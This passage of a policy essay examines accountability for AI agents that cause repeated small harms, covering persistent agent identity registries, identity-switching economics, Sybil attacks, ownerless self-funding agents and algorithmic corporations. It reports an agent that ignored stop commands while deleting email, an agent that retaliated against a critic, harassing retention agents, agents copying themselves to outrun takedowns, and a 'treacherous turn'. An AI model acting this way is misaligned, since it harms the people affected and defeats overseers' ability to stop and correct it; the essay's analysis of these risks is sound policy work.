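A better answer is to test newcomers too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed communities where anyone can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name. Cooperation can survive there only if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have earned some trust. If a person had to check every new refund agent's refusals at first, the supplier would gain nothing by renaming an agent, and the improved agent would face no disadvantage. The drawback is that honest newcomers would start more slowly.

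The objection is harder to answer when the harm is rare. A small developer might need years to collect the 30,000 clean conversations expected of a repaired retention agent. The agent could then carry the record for most of its commercial life, even if the first repair worked. Supervised work should count towards the total, so that the developer can earn money from the agent while collecting the evidence.

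For minor harms, the record could also expire, as a trucking violation does after two years. The expiry period should include only time when the agent is working and someone is checking its decisions, because its weights don't change while they are in storage.

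## What a system of persistent agent identity would need

The succession rule works only if somebody can tell which agent refused a refund, what it was running on that day and who controls it. A persistent identity would make that possible. It is an identifier that keeps an agent's record attached to the agent across sessions, copies, updates and deployers. The system needs seven parts: an identifier, proof that an action came from its holder, a link to a responsible person, a version history, a shared incident record, rules of access, and a way to correct or appeal an entry. Between them, banks, websites and credit agencies already run something like each part, but nobody has combined the parts for AI agents on a large scale.

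### One refusal, from the action to the record

Suppose a customer returns a $6 phone case on day 12 of a 30-day return period, and the refund agent refuses her because it misreads the purchase date. The agent's software sends her a machine-readable receipt with the refusal. The receipt includes identifiers for the instance that made the decision, the shop, the supplier, the model and the instructions, so a monitor can decide later which of them to keep a record on.

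Anyone could type those identifiers into a fake receipt, so the software adds a digital signature, which it computes from the receipt's text and a secret number called the private key. A registry publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one. If someone changes $6 to $60 on the receipt, the check fails. The private key should stay in the software around the model, where the model can't read it, because a customer might persuade the model to reveal it. A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, which could have been stolen.

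The registry then links the identifiers to the shop's and the supplier's legal names and to a contact who can switch the agent off. This customer already knows which shop refused her, so the link matters much less to her than it would have to Scott Shambaugh, who still can't say publicly who ran the agent that attacked him.

The supplier keeps a version history, which is a dated list of changes to the weights, instructions and tools, and gives the registry a fingerprint of each version. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, but doesn't reveal what the file contains. The supplier can keep its instructions secret, but it can't give an investigator a different set six months later without the mismatch showing. If the agent refused the customer at 2 p.m. and the supplier changed the instructions at 4 p.m., the investigator knows to replay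 her request with the old instructions.

Once a checker confirms that the refusal was wrong, the monitor adds an entry to the shared incident record with the kind of harm, the amount, the version and, if known, the cause. The entry is one of 4,000 that month. A receipt takes up about a kilobyte, so a million decisions fit into a gigabyte. Storing the receipts costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is in checking them.

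The customer should be able to see her own entry, the shop should see the entries about its own requests, and the supplier should see everything about its agent. Other businesses need the agent's error rate and any current restrictions on it, but not the customer's name or what she bought.

The shop may object that the phone case came back scratched. Somebody independent of both sides should decide, and the registry should mark the entry as corrected but keep the original, so that nobody can quietly remove a bad record. American credit agencies have a comparable duty to investigate entries that consumers dispute, generally within 30 days. The duty is needed because a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study found that about one in five consumers had an error on at least one credit report. A registry that depends on AI checkers could easily have a higher error rate.

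### The main designs

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed the basic idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each instance, such as a single chat session, an ID and attach information, including safety certificates, that others could look up before dealing with it. They compare this to aircraft, where an investigator wants to identify a particular Boeing 747 and also to learn about others of the same type. They think IDs are most justified where a system can have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

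*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, extends this to shared systems outside the agent that attribute its actions, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm. These systems include incident reporting and "rollbacks", which undo an agent's action. A shop can undo a wrong refusal by paying $6, but no one can undo a personal attack that thousands of people have read.

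Tobin South and colleagues concentrate on proof and permission in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. It uses one digital token to identify the user, another to describe the agent, and a third to record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A shop could check that a shopping agent acts for a customer and may spend up to $100. This is the easiest design to adopt, because websites already use the underlying standards. But the tokens don't record the agent's past conduct, so an agent with a terrible record could still present valid ones.

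Companies already use identity systems for agents on their own networks, and *Law at the Speed of AI* gives Microsoft Entra Agent ID as an example. It says current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized it. Identity systems that work between companies are less developed. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* quoted an assessment that the infrastructure for checking an unfamiliar agent's identity and permissions "does not yet exist at scale".

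The US standards institute NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and asked for comments by 2 April on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The article argues that this makes agent risk a compliance obligation, which seems premature because the initiative is meant to produce voluntary guidelines. The guidelines could still matter a great deal if large customers start requiring them in contracts.

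The ERC-8004 registries are the closest thing to a public record that works across companies. ERC-8004 is a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. Its designers proposed it in August 2025, and the registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identifier and a link to a description, another holds customers' ratings, and a third holds the results of outside checks.

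An agent's owner can reply to a bad rating, for example by showing that she paid a refund, but no judge can overturn a false one. The owner can also sell the identifier, and the ratings go with it. A buyer could then attach two years of good reviews to an agent that didn't earn them.

| Design | Parts it mainly supplies | How far in use |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Identifier and attached information | Research proposal |
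| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Links to people, incident reports, remedies | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | Proof, link to a user, limits on permission | Proposal built on standards already in wide use |
| NIST's identity work | Guidance on identity and permission | Voluntary and in preparation |
| ERC-8004 | Identifier, proof, public ratings | Running since January 2026 |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Link to a legal person, legal limits, revocation | Proposed design, with practical testing still an open question |

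The last row is the system that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes. It would register each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, and attach machine-readable legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. The refund agent's terms could include the returns policy and the relevant consumer law. This would help with a refusal that plainly contradicts the policy, but if the checking software misreads the date as the agent did, it will approve the mistake.

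### Whether any law requires registration

No country seems to require the registration of ordinary AI agents yet, although several governments are working on it.

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said in June 2026 that his country would be the first to give agents digital identities. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that an owner could, for instance, limit an agent to viewing data or let it make payments up to a set amount. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that by October the plan had narrowed, with companies unable to register agents at first and each private individual limited to one. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, stressed that the code is an additional one for the person and that the agent gets no identity of its own.

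Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its main objection was that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also authenticate itself as strongly as a national ID card allows. Registration alone would be like giving the refund receipt an identifier but no signature. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill aims to distinguish a person's actions from her agent's and to tie the agent's actions to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Registration is voluntary. The bill leaves out companies for now, so it wouldn't cover the refund agent.

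China's plans are the most ambitious. A framework from May 2026 includes a national platform that would assign digital IDs to agents, and filing requirements in high-risk sectors such as healthcare (City News Service, *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). A voluntary national standard followed in June, covering everything from registering an agent to its use of outside services (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*). Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, presents it as a way to cut costs and improve security. China's plan for the years to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan doesn't yet specify how to authenticate an agent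 or establish its authority to act for a user. Cybernetica found much the same gap in Estonia's bill.

The United States has only bills. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The draft covers agents that deal with platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, quotes its requirement that such an agent act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". This would describe the permission part of an identity system well, but an agent could meet the requirement and still make the same small mistake thousands of times.

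Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards and best practices for finding, verifying and controlling agents on an organisation's network, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. That would be useful to a hospital that doesn't know what is running on its computers. Gottheimer compares the bill to a driver's licence for every agent, but unlike the rules on driver's licences, the standards would be voluntary.

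Some laws require the registration of AI companies or systems, but not of individual agents. New York's largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU AI Act will require providers to enter most high-risk systems in a database once the postponed rules apply, but the high-risk category excludes customer service.

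Financial regulation has a better precedent. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report when an algorithm made a trading decision and to identify the algorithm by a unique code, which they must use consistently. So regulators can already demand persistent identifiers for automated decision-makers, at least in an industry where every firm needs a licence and has to report its transactions anyway.

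### Why an identity must be costly to discard

A hypothetical shopping agent overcharges customers by 50 cents on each grocery order. After 100 orders, a monitor can show a pattern and bans the agent, but its operator has already gained $50. A new identity costs $1, so if customers trust newcomers at once, the operator has made $49 and can start again that afternoon. Using twenty such identities a day would bring in $980, even if the monitor kept a perfect record of each one.

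Misconduct stops paying when

chance of being caught × value lost with the identity ≥ gain from misconduct

The gain here is the total from all the small harms committed before the ban. At 50 cents an order, an agent that handles 10,000 orders before anyone notices produces a gain of $5,000, so slower monitoring requires a more expensive identity.

Friedman and Resnick modeled many players who meet at random, eventually leave, sometimes make mistakes, and can change their names whenever they like. They proved that, in this model, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept worse treatment at first. The "social cost" in their paper's title falls on honest newcomers, who bear the consequences of what others did under discarded names.

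For the shopping agent, the remedies compare as follows, assuming that the monitor always catches the operator in the end:

| Remedy | Result for an operator who cheats and is caught | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains $49 | $1 |
| A $60 deposit, lost after misconduct | Loses $11 | $1, and about $3 a year in lost interest |
| Probation, with a person checking the first 200 orders at 30 cents each | Loses $11 | $61 |
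| One identity per company, if a new company costs $40 | Gains $9 | $41 |
| One identity per human being | Gains $49 but gives up all future income from agents | $1 and an identity check |

The deposit is cheap for honest operators because they get it back, and it leaves money to repay victims. But it has to be much larger when detection is poor. It must be about $100 if the monitor catches half of the offenders, and about $500 if it catches one in ten. It also has to grow with the number of orders, because a busy agent can gain more before a ban. Friedman and Resnick make a related objection to entry fees, that they keep out honest people who can't afford them.

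Probation requires little capital, deters cheats, and produces evidence about the agent. But the honest newcomer never gets her $60 back, and she has to pay again if she launches a second agent that is unlike the first. Probation also fails against an agent that behaves well for 200 orders and then starts cheating, unless the checks continue at random afterwards.

A limit of one identity per legal person is easy to evade, because companies are legal persons too. Registering one in Kentucky costs $40, which is less than the operator gains from a single round of cheating. As with the chameleon carriers, the registry has to identify the people who control each company. Then an operator who cheats can't get a new identity by registering another company, and if she expected to earn $10 a month from honest agents over the next year, she gives up $120 to gain $49. This won't deter somebody who was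 already planning to leave the business.

A sensible system would combine these measures. A supplier of refund agents has a known owner and plenty of business to lose, so a record tied to its owner and a short period of supervised work are probably enough. An anonymous operator who wants to handle other people's money should also have to pay a deposit.

### Many identities under one actor

An operator can also hold many identities at once. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named this the Sybil attack in 2002. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one actor can almost always pose as many.

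The main danger for repeated small harms is dilution, where a supplier's errors are spread across many identities. The refund agent's supplier could register 1,000 identities, each handling 1,000 requests a month. The stricter test for a doubled error rate needs about 10,300 requests on average, so the monitor would take about ten months to flag any one identity. If all the identities can be traced to the same supplier, the monitor can pool their records and detect the doubled rate in under eight hours.

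Fake identities can also distort a reputation. The operator of the shopping agent can create 200 fake customers for $1 each and have them all praise the agent or complain about a competitor. The ERC-8004 standard bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from another account, and according to the standard's security notes, such attacks can inflate a reputation. Accepting ratings only with a signed receipt from a paid order makes the fraud more expensive, but it doesn't stop an operator who sells things to herself.

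A ban on multiple identities would be too strict. A company needs thousands of instances, and a person may reasonably want one agent for her job and another for her medical appointments. She should be able to have as many identifiers as she likes, provided that the registry links them all to her and the monitor adds up their records.

Agents that create other agents make this harder. In the story of the slow internet connection, one Claude started seventeen copies of itself. If the original had permission to spend $100 and every copy inherited it, together they could spend $1,800. Under a safer rule, each agent signs a certificate for any agent it creates, granting the new agent no more than a share of its creator's permissions. The original might keep $15 and give each copy $5. Anyone who deals with a copy can follow the certificates back to the original and its owner, and cancelling the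 original's certificate cancels all the copies' certificates too.

*Law at the Speed of AI* supports part of this by counting an agent that another agent created, including a copy of itself, as an agent. Copies therefore aren't exempt from registration just because no human started them. Arbel and colleagues also propose a certificate, which would belong to a company-like body with human owners. The body's AI manager could pass limited permissions down to other AIs, and an act without the certificate would have no legal effect. This gives an agent a strong reason to use its certificate when it signs a contract or applies for a loan. But harassment doesn't depend on legal effect, so an agent that sends abusive messages could leave the certificate out.

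### Surveillance, small developers and false reports

If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a dating site and a trade union can find out that they are dealing with the same person, even if that person has never harmed anybody. South Korea's real-name rule is a warning. From 2007 it made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of a portal and its sister social network. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because illegal posts hadn't clearly declined.

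The agent can avoid leaving much of the trail by showing each website a different identifier, which only the registry can link to the others. OpenID Connect already offers this option for people. With separate identifiers, the pharmacy and the dating site can't match their records, but the monitor can still total the agent's errors. The registry becomes an attractive target for hackers, so it should hold as little data as possible and release a private user's name only under a court order.

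Friedman and Resnick describe a more private method, in which an office checks a person's identity and then signs an identifier it can't see. The office knows she has received one and won't give her another for the same purpose, so she can't discard a bad record. But it doesn't know which identifier is hers, so nobody can look up her name, not even someone she has harmed. The method is better suited to a discussion forum, where a ban is the worst penalty, than to an agent that can spend money.

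Small developers would pay more per request than large ones. If registration and audits cost $10,000 a year, they add less than a tenth of a cent to each of the refund agent's requests, but more than 8 cents to each request for a rival that handles 10,000 a month. Deposits and probation would increase the burden. The charges should therefore depend on volume and on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads public web pages probably doesn't need an identity.

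False reports are a danger to developers of every size. Requiring a signed receipt with each complaint rules out complaints about invented transactions, but a customer can still lie about the condition of her shoes, and a competitor can pay people to do so. Requiring too much proof deters legitimate complaints, because few people will upload photographs and fill in forms over $6. A better approach is to make complaints easy to file, check a random sample, and impose penalties only for confirmed errors.

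The person who complains also needs protection. Sellers on eBay used to answer bad reviews with bad reviews of the buyer, which made buyers reluctant to be frank. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback. An agent can retaliate much more elaborately, as MJ Rathbun did against Shambaugh. The registry should therefore hide a complainant's name from the agent and, where possible, from its operator.

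### Agents outside the system

A developer that runs its own model can attach an identity to everything the model does. It can't do this for an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight, and open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An operator who wants to avoid identification therefore gives up little capability by using an open-weight model, and can delete any identifier the developer builds into the software.

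The alternative is to check identity before granting access. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. A bank can do this fairly easily because it already identifies its customers. A wiki that strangers can edit would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they are human, because unregistered agents would pose as them. People who have never used an agent would then lose some privacy. Most open sites would probably do better to limit how much any newcomer can do in a day.

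The hardest case is an agent that pays its own way and has no active owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that such agents could exist soon. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its operating costs, and hard to remove when it can start new copies faster than others shut them down:

expected revenue ≥ operating costs

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

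Qu and colleagues cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, so an agent with those earnings and costs would have about $32 left over. However, the two figures come from different systems, and the earnings are the agent builder's own claim. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. A leading agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in a 2025 test, though agents have improved considerably since.

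A link to a responsible person is of little use if that person has died or lost interest. One precaution is to make every identity expire unless a living person renews it, perhaps every 90 days. An abandoned agent would then lose access to banks and shops that require a valid identity, even if nobody noticed its owner was gone.

Deposits would still work for an agent without an owner. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring such an agent to post a bond or carry insurance, and giving the authorities a way to freeze its funds. But the agent would probably keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the key can use and nobody can shut down. A court would have to act outside the wallet, for example by intercepting the money when the agent tries to exchange it, or by ordering the issuer of a dollar-backed token to freeze it.

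Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make ownerless agents rarer but can't rule them out. Making them rarer helps a lot with small harms, because an agent that no bank, shop or large website will deal with has few opportunities to overcharge anybody. It could still send spam and edit wikis, and its victims would have nobody to ask for compensation.

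## Whether sanctions should fall on people or on the agent

Suppose the registry shows 4,000 wrong refusals by the refund agent last month, along with the names of its supplier and the 2,000 businesses that use it. The regulator still has to decide whom to sanction. Most lawyers would choose among the companies. Some legal scholars think the agent itself should also face sanctions, because the people behind it can't supervise everything it does.

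### The case for holding only people and organisations responsible

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, defends the first position in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever answers for a harm must be able to bear a sanction, repair the damage and face the aftermath.
2. An AI agent can write an apology, but it can't do any of those things.
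3. A person therefore has to answer for what the agent does.
4. If the law treated the agent as a person, its owners could blame it and escape. Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering".

Under one proposal, a publicly named person would define what each agent may do, to whom and with what data. That person would remain answerable even if the agent exceeded those limits, and could always switch it off. On this view, a regulator would use an agent's record to identify which company has to investigate, pay or stop, not to hold it against the agent.

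Air Canada tried something like responsibility laundering when it argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, and the tribunal readily rejected this. The danger may be greater inside companies. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. They attributed the documents to an unnamed AI tool for one group, to a colleague named Alex for another, and to an AI team member named Alex-3 for a third.

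Across all the managers, it made little difference whether the AI was presented as an employee called Alex-3 or as an unnamed tool. But managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the tool's. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* also reports that managers who reviewed the AI employee's documents were 44% more likely to pass them to somebody else for review. The 16% figure is uncertain because each group may have included fewer than 100 managers who thought of AI as a teammate or employee. The researchers had only 813 reliable responses, and about 31% of the managers they surveyed said they thought of AI that way.

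Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research that seems to conflict with this finding. When a team made a morally serious mistake and responsibility was unclear, people blamed a human member more if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, even when they were the human being blamed. The two findings are compatible, since a manager can check an AI's work less carefully and still get the blame when it fails. Neither study tested what would happen if the law recognised an agent as a person.

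Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard compare AI agents to animals in medieval English law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They sort agents by level of danger and by whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: the owner fixes mistakes and compensates victims | Fox: people mostly tolerate it |
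| High risk | Pit bull: the owner faces closer regulation | Wolf: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

Their example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. The refund agent also looks like a Pomeranian if we consider only one refusal, but it harms 4,000 people a month. A regulator should therefore classify agents by their total harm as well as by the worst thing they might do.

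The law on dogs has another useful rule, which the magazine doesn't mention. Traditionally, an owner who knew, or had reason to know, that his dog tended to bite was liable for a bite without further proof of carelessness. An agent's record could provide that kind of knowledge. After the first month's figures, the refund agent's supplier could no longer claim ignorance, although a shop that had seen only two wrong refusals still could.

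The Harvard group only partly belongs to the first camp. Weinstock suggests that when nobody can trace an autonomous agent to a human, the law could hold the agent itself liable, as it does a corporation. He also suggests compensating victims through insurance pools or government funds.

### The case for sanctioning the agent

Arbel and colleagues agree that owners should answer for harms they could reasonably have prevented. They think this leaves too many harms uncovered, for the following reasons:

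1. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that no human fully controls.
2. An owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.
3. Punishing her for a harm she couldn't practically have prevented won't prevent the next one.
4. A capable agent changes its plans when their costs change.
5. The law can therefore deter the agent directly, by making harmful conduct set back its goals.

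The first two premises are plausible. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. The case also shows a practical gap in Schiavi's proposal, because a right to switch an agent off is useful only if the switch works when the agent ignores instructions.

The third premise is much weaker for repeated small harms. The refund agent's supplier can reduce wrong refusals without predicting any of them, just as a bottling plant can reduce its rate of broken seals without watching every bottle. Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case when a harm is rare and surprising, or when the owner is dead, bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

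The evidence offered for the fourth premise is an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and see how language models respond. The simulation can show that a model responds to a penalty just described to it. It is weaker evidence about an agent in the middle of a long job, because the agent may have no information about penalties.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

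Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to give agents something to lose. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but humans listed in a public registry would own it.

An A-corp's AI manager would control the A-corp's money and the digital certificate that every official act must carry. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of his job. An A-corp couldn't avoid liability by blaming a rogue copy, because the law would treat every act under the A-corp's certificate as its own.

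An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could still reach their other assets if, for example, they used the A-corp to hide fraud or gave it too little money to cover its liabilities. Anyone who negligently built a harmful AI also couldn't use the A-corp to avoid liability. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to adopt the new form, and they are open to removing it if it works badly.

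An A-corp's certificate would provide thin identity, a link to responsible humans. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop thick identity, meaning stable goals that a sanction can affect. They reason that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so an AI that controls an A-corp's resources has a reason to guard them.

In one example, the manager is a copy of Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access to the A-corp. The manager might let the second copy research the price of a car to the airport but not spend money freely, since it could use the money to book the flight to Copenhagen. If the second copy proved reliable, the manager could gradually extend its permissions.

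Some managers will trust the wrong AIs, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose most powerful AIs share the same goals. Outsiders would not need to know how many AIs an A-corp contained or how they worked.

This is a clever way around the problem of counting agents, and human companies give it some support, since they survive changes of staff and restrict who can spend their money. But embezzlement and feuds between departments are common even in old, successful firms, so competition won't necessarily produce a unified agent.

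Competition is a bigger problem for small harms because it rewards dishonest profit as well as honest profit. If one A-corp wrongly keeps $24,000 a month in refunds and is seldom fined, it can buy more computing power than an honest competitor. Its AIs may well come to share a stable goal, but that goal could include refusing valid refunds. The A-corp would then be easy to identify and sue, but whether it stopped refusing them would depend on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it.

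### What it takes for a fine to deter

Suppose the refund agent belongs to an A-corp, which keeps the $24,000 a month that customers lose to wrong refusals, instead of the 2,000 businesses that keep it in the original example. As with the shopping agent's deposit, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. If that chance is 0.1, the fine must exceed $240,000 for each month's gain, or $2.88 million if the wrong refusals continue for a year. It must be even larger if the A-corp might close or run out of money before the fine is due.

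| Chance of detection | Fine needed for each month's gain | If there is also a 50% chance that the A-corp can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| 50% | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| 90% | $26,667 | $53,333 |

With better detection, a much smaller fine is enough. This is a reason to pool the businesses' records, which would make a month of doubled errors very hard to miss, rather than threaten penalties that few suppliers could pay.

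Limited liability also limits deterrence. If the A-corp owns $100,000, it can't lose more than that, whatever fine a court imposes. With a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most $10,000, compared with a month's gain of $24,000. The owners could make the problem worse by withdrawing the profits, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it up. A regulator could require A-corps to hold more capital or buy insurance, but this would be expensive for small, honest ones.

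A fine, however large, won't deter an agent that doesn't expect it. An instance of the refund agent that runs only long enough to answer one customer's request won't remember last month's fine. The AI manager could mention the fine in every instance's instructions, but it would first have to recognize that the refusals led to it.

To be deterred by a fine, the agent also has to value the assets at risk. A retention agent, for example, might be instructed to judge its success only by how many customers stay. A fine would then matter to its plans only if the A-corp became too poor to keep it running. Until then, it would have no reason to stop sending guilt-laden messages that keep customers. If it were instructed to judge its success by profit after fines, the same fine could change its behaviour immediately.

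The A-corp has an advantage on the last condition, that the agent is still running when the fine falls due. Its instances may run for only minutes, but the A-corp and its bank account can last for years. The advantage is smaller for the self-funding agents that Qu and colleagues describe, which could move their money and start copies elsewhere before a court ruled.

A fourth condition, which matters most for the refund agent, is that a different choice would avoid the harm. If the agent misreads purchase dates, threatening it won't make it read them correctly. The fine might lead the AI manager to pay for a repair or switch to another model. But then the AI manager is doing the job of a human manager at the supplier, and the law can already fine the supplier, so an A-corp would add little. It could add more for the retention agent, which harasses customers because harassment works, provided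 that someone has also corrected that agent's measure of success.

### Objections to giving agents assets

One objection to A-corps is that they rely on anthropomorphism, treating AIs as if they were human. Penalties work on people partly because people feel fear and pain, which an AI may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that they don't assume that AIs have feelings. They define an agent as something that acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, and such a thing can respond to a penalty without fearing it.

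This is a good reply because it makes the objection testable. A tester could vary the fine described in the retention agent's instructions and count how often the agent harasses customers. If the fine made no difference, there would be no case for punishing that agent. The reply doesn't fully answer Schiavi, who wants somebody to face the victim and take responsibility for what happened. But a customer who has lost $6 mostly wants the money back, and an A-corp could pay her.

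Another objection is that letting an AI accumulate property could hasten a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. Arbel and colleagues answer that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's property more easily than hidden wealth. Lawful income would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to resist a rebel.

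That is only partly convincing. Confiscation deters an agent while it expects courts to be able to enforce their orders, but a treacherous turn would come when it no longer expected this. The other A-corps wouldn't provide much protection either if most of them ran on the same model, since copies tend to fail together. Arbel and colleagues themselves say that A-corps can't fully solve alignment, the problem of reliably giving AIs the goals people intend.

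One objection is that successful A-corps could reduce human power by leaving AIs in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People would still have the vote, and could ban A-corps from critical sectors or let them grow only if they had a trustworthy record.

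This is the weakest of their replies. Voting protects people only if wealth doesn't buy too much political influence, and the objection is largely about cases where it does. Governments could also tax AI companies without creating A-corps. Limiting an agent's growth according to its record is a good idea, but a regulator could apply the same limit to a supplier run by humans.

Arbel and colleagues list evasion by switching identities as a further challenge, but don't return to it in their replies to objections. They do note that registering and funding a new A-corp costs money, which discourages AIs from creating one for every instance. As with any other identity, this cost protects against repeated small harms only if it exceeds what the harms bring in.

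### Developer, deployer or both

If the regulator sanctions companies instead, it should consider what each one can see and change.

| | What it can see | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| A shop that deploys the agent | Its own 500 requests a month, with about two wrong refusals | Its returns policy, or its decision to use the agent |
| The supplier | All million requests, if it keeps the logs | The shared instructions and tools, and the choice of model |
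| The model's developer | Perhaps the text the model processes, but seldom whether a refund was due | The model's weights |

Making only the shops liable is simplest for customers, who know where they bought their shoes. But no single shop would owe enough to justify a $50,000 repair, and most couldn't repair the agent anyway.

The shops could try to recover the money from the supplier under their contracts, but suppliers often want their customers to bear the cost. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 warns in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) that a vendor may ask its customers to protect it from liability, and advises them to negotiate. A shop with two wrong refusals a month has little bargaining power and little reason to negotiate.

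Suppose instead that the supplier alone is liable for the $12,000 a month that customers lose to the excess errors. If it always has to pay, a $50,000 repair that removes those errors pays for itself in just over four months. If it has to pay in only one month out of ten, the repair takes about three and a half years to pay off, and the supplier may not bother. The same calculation would apply to the developer if the fault were in the model. But if the shops never had to pay, they would have less reason to keep their returns policies up to date.

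Shared liability works best here. The shop should refund the customer in full, because she shouldn't have to find out which company caused the error. The supplier should reimburse the shop for errors beyond the human rate, unless the shop's own policy caused them. If replaying the requests shows that the model's weights caused the errors, the supplier should be able to recover its costs from the developer. The companies will argue about the cause, but unlike the customer, they have the logs to investigate it.

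Yao also divides responsibility according to what happened between the user and the agent. When an agent drifts from its task, he compares it to an employee on a "frolic", an outing of the employee's own for which the employer usually isn't liable, and he turns to the law on defective products. When an agent is a pure tool, under a person's step-by-step control, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. This division helps in a single dispute, but when small harms form a pattern, a court also needs to know which company could have seen the total harm.

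Managers don't agree on who should answer within a company either. In October 2026, the Wharton School published a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, which Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* summarises. Asked who is responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential mistake, they answered:

- the employee using it: about a quarter
- that employee's manager: about a quarter
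- the company's risk team: about a quarter
- the AI vendor: about 10%
- not sure: about 10%

These opinions about blame don't change who is legally liable. Many of the managers may also have had little experience of the problem. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh reports in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* that only 17% let AI act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks, while the rest had a person approve its work or make the final decision. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often answered that they had never thought about it.

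The low figure for vendors is worrying if managers would treat a pattern of small errors the same way. A company that blames its own employee for two wrong refusals may not report them to the vendor, which may be the only company able to see the other 3,998 wrong refusals.

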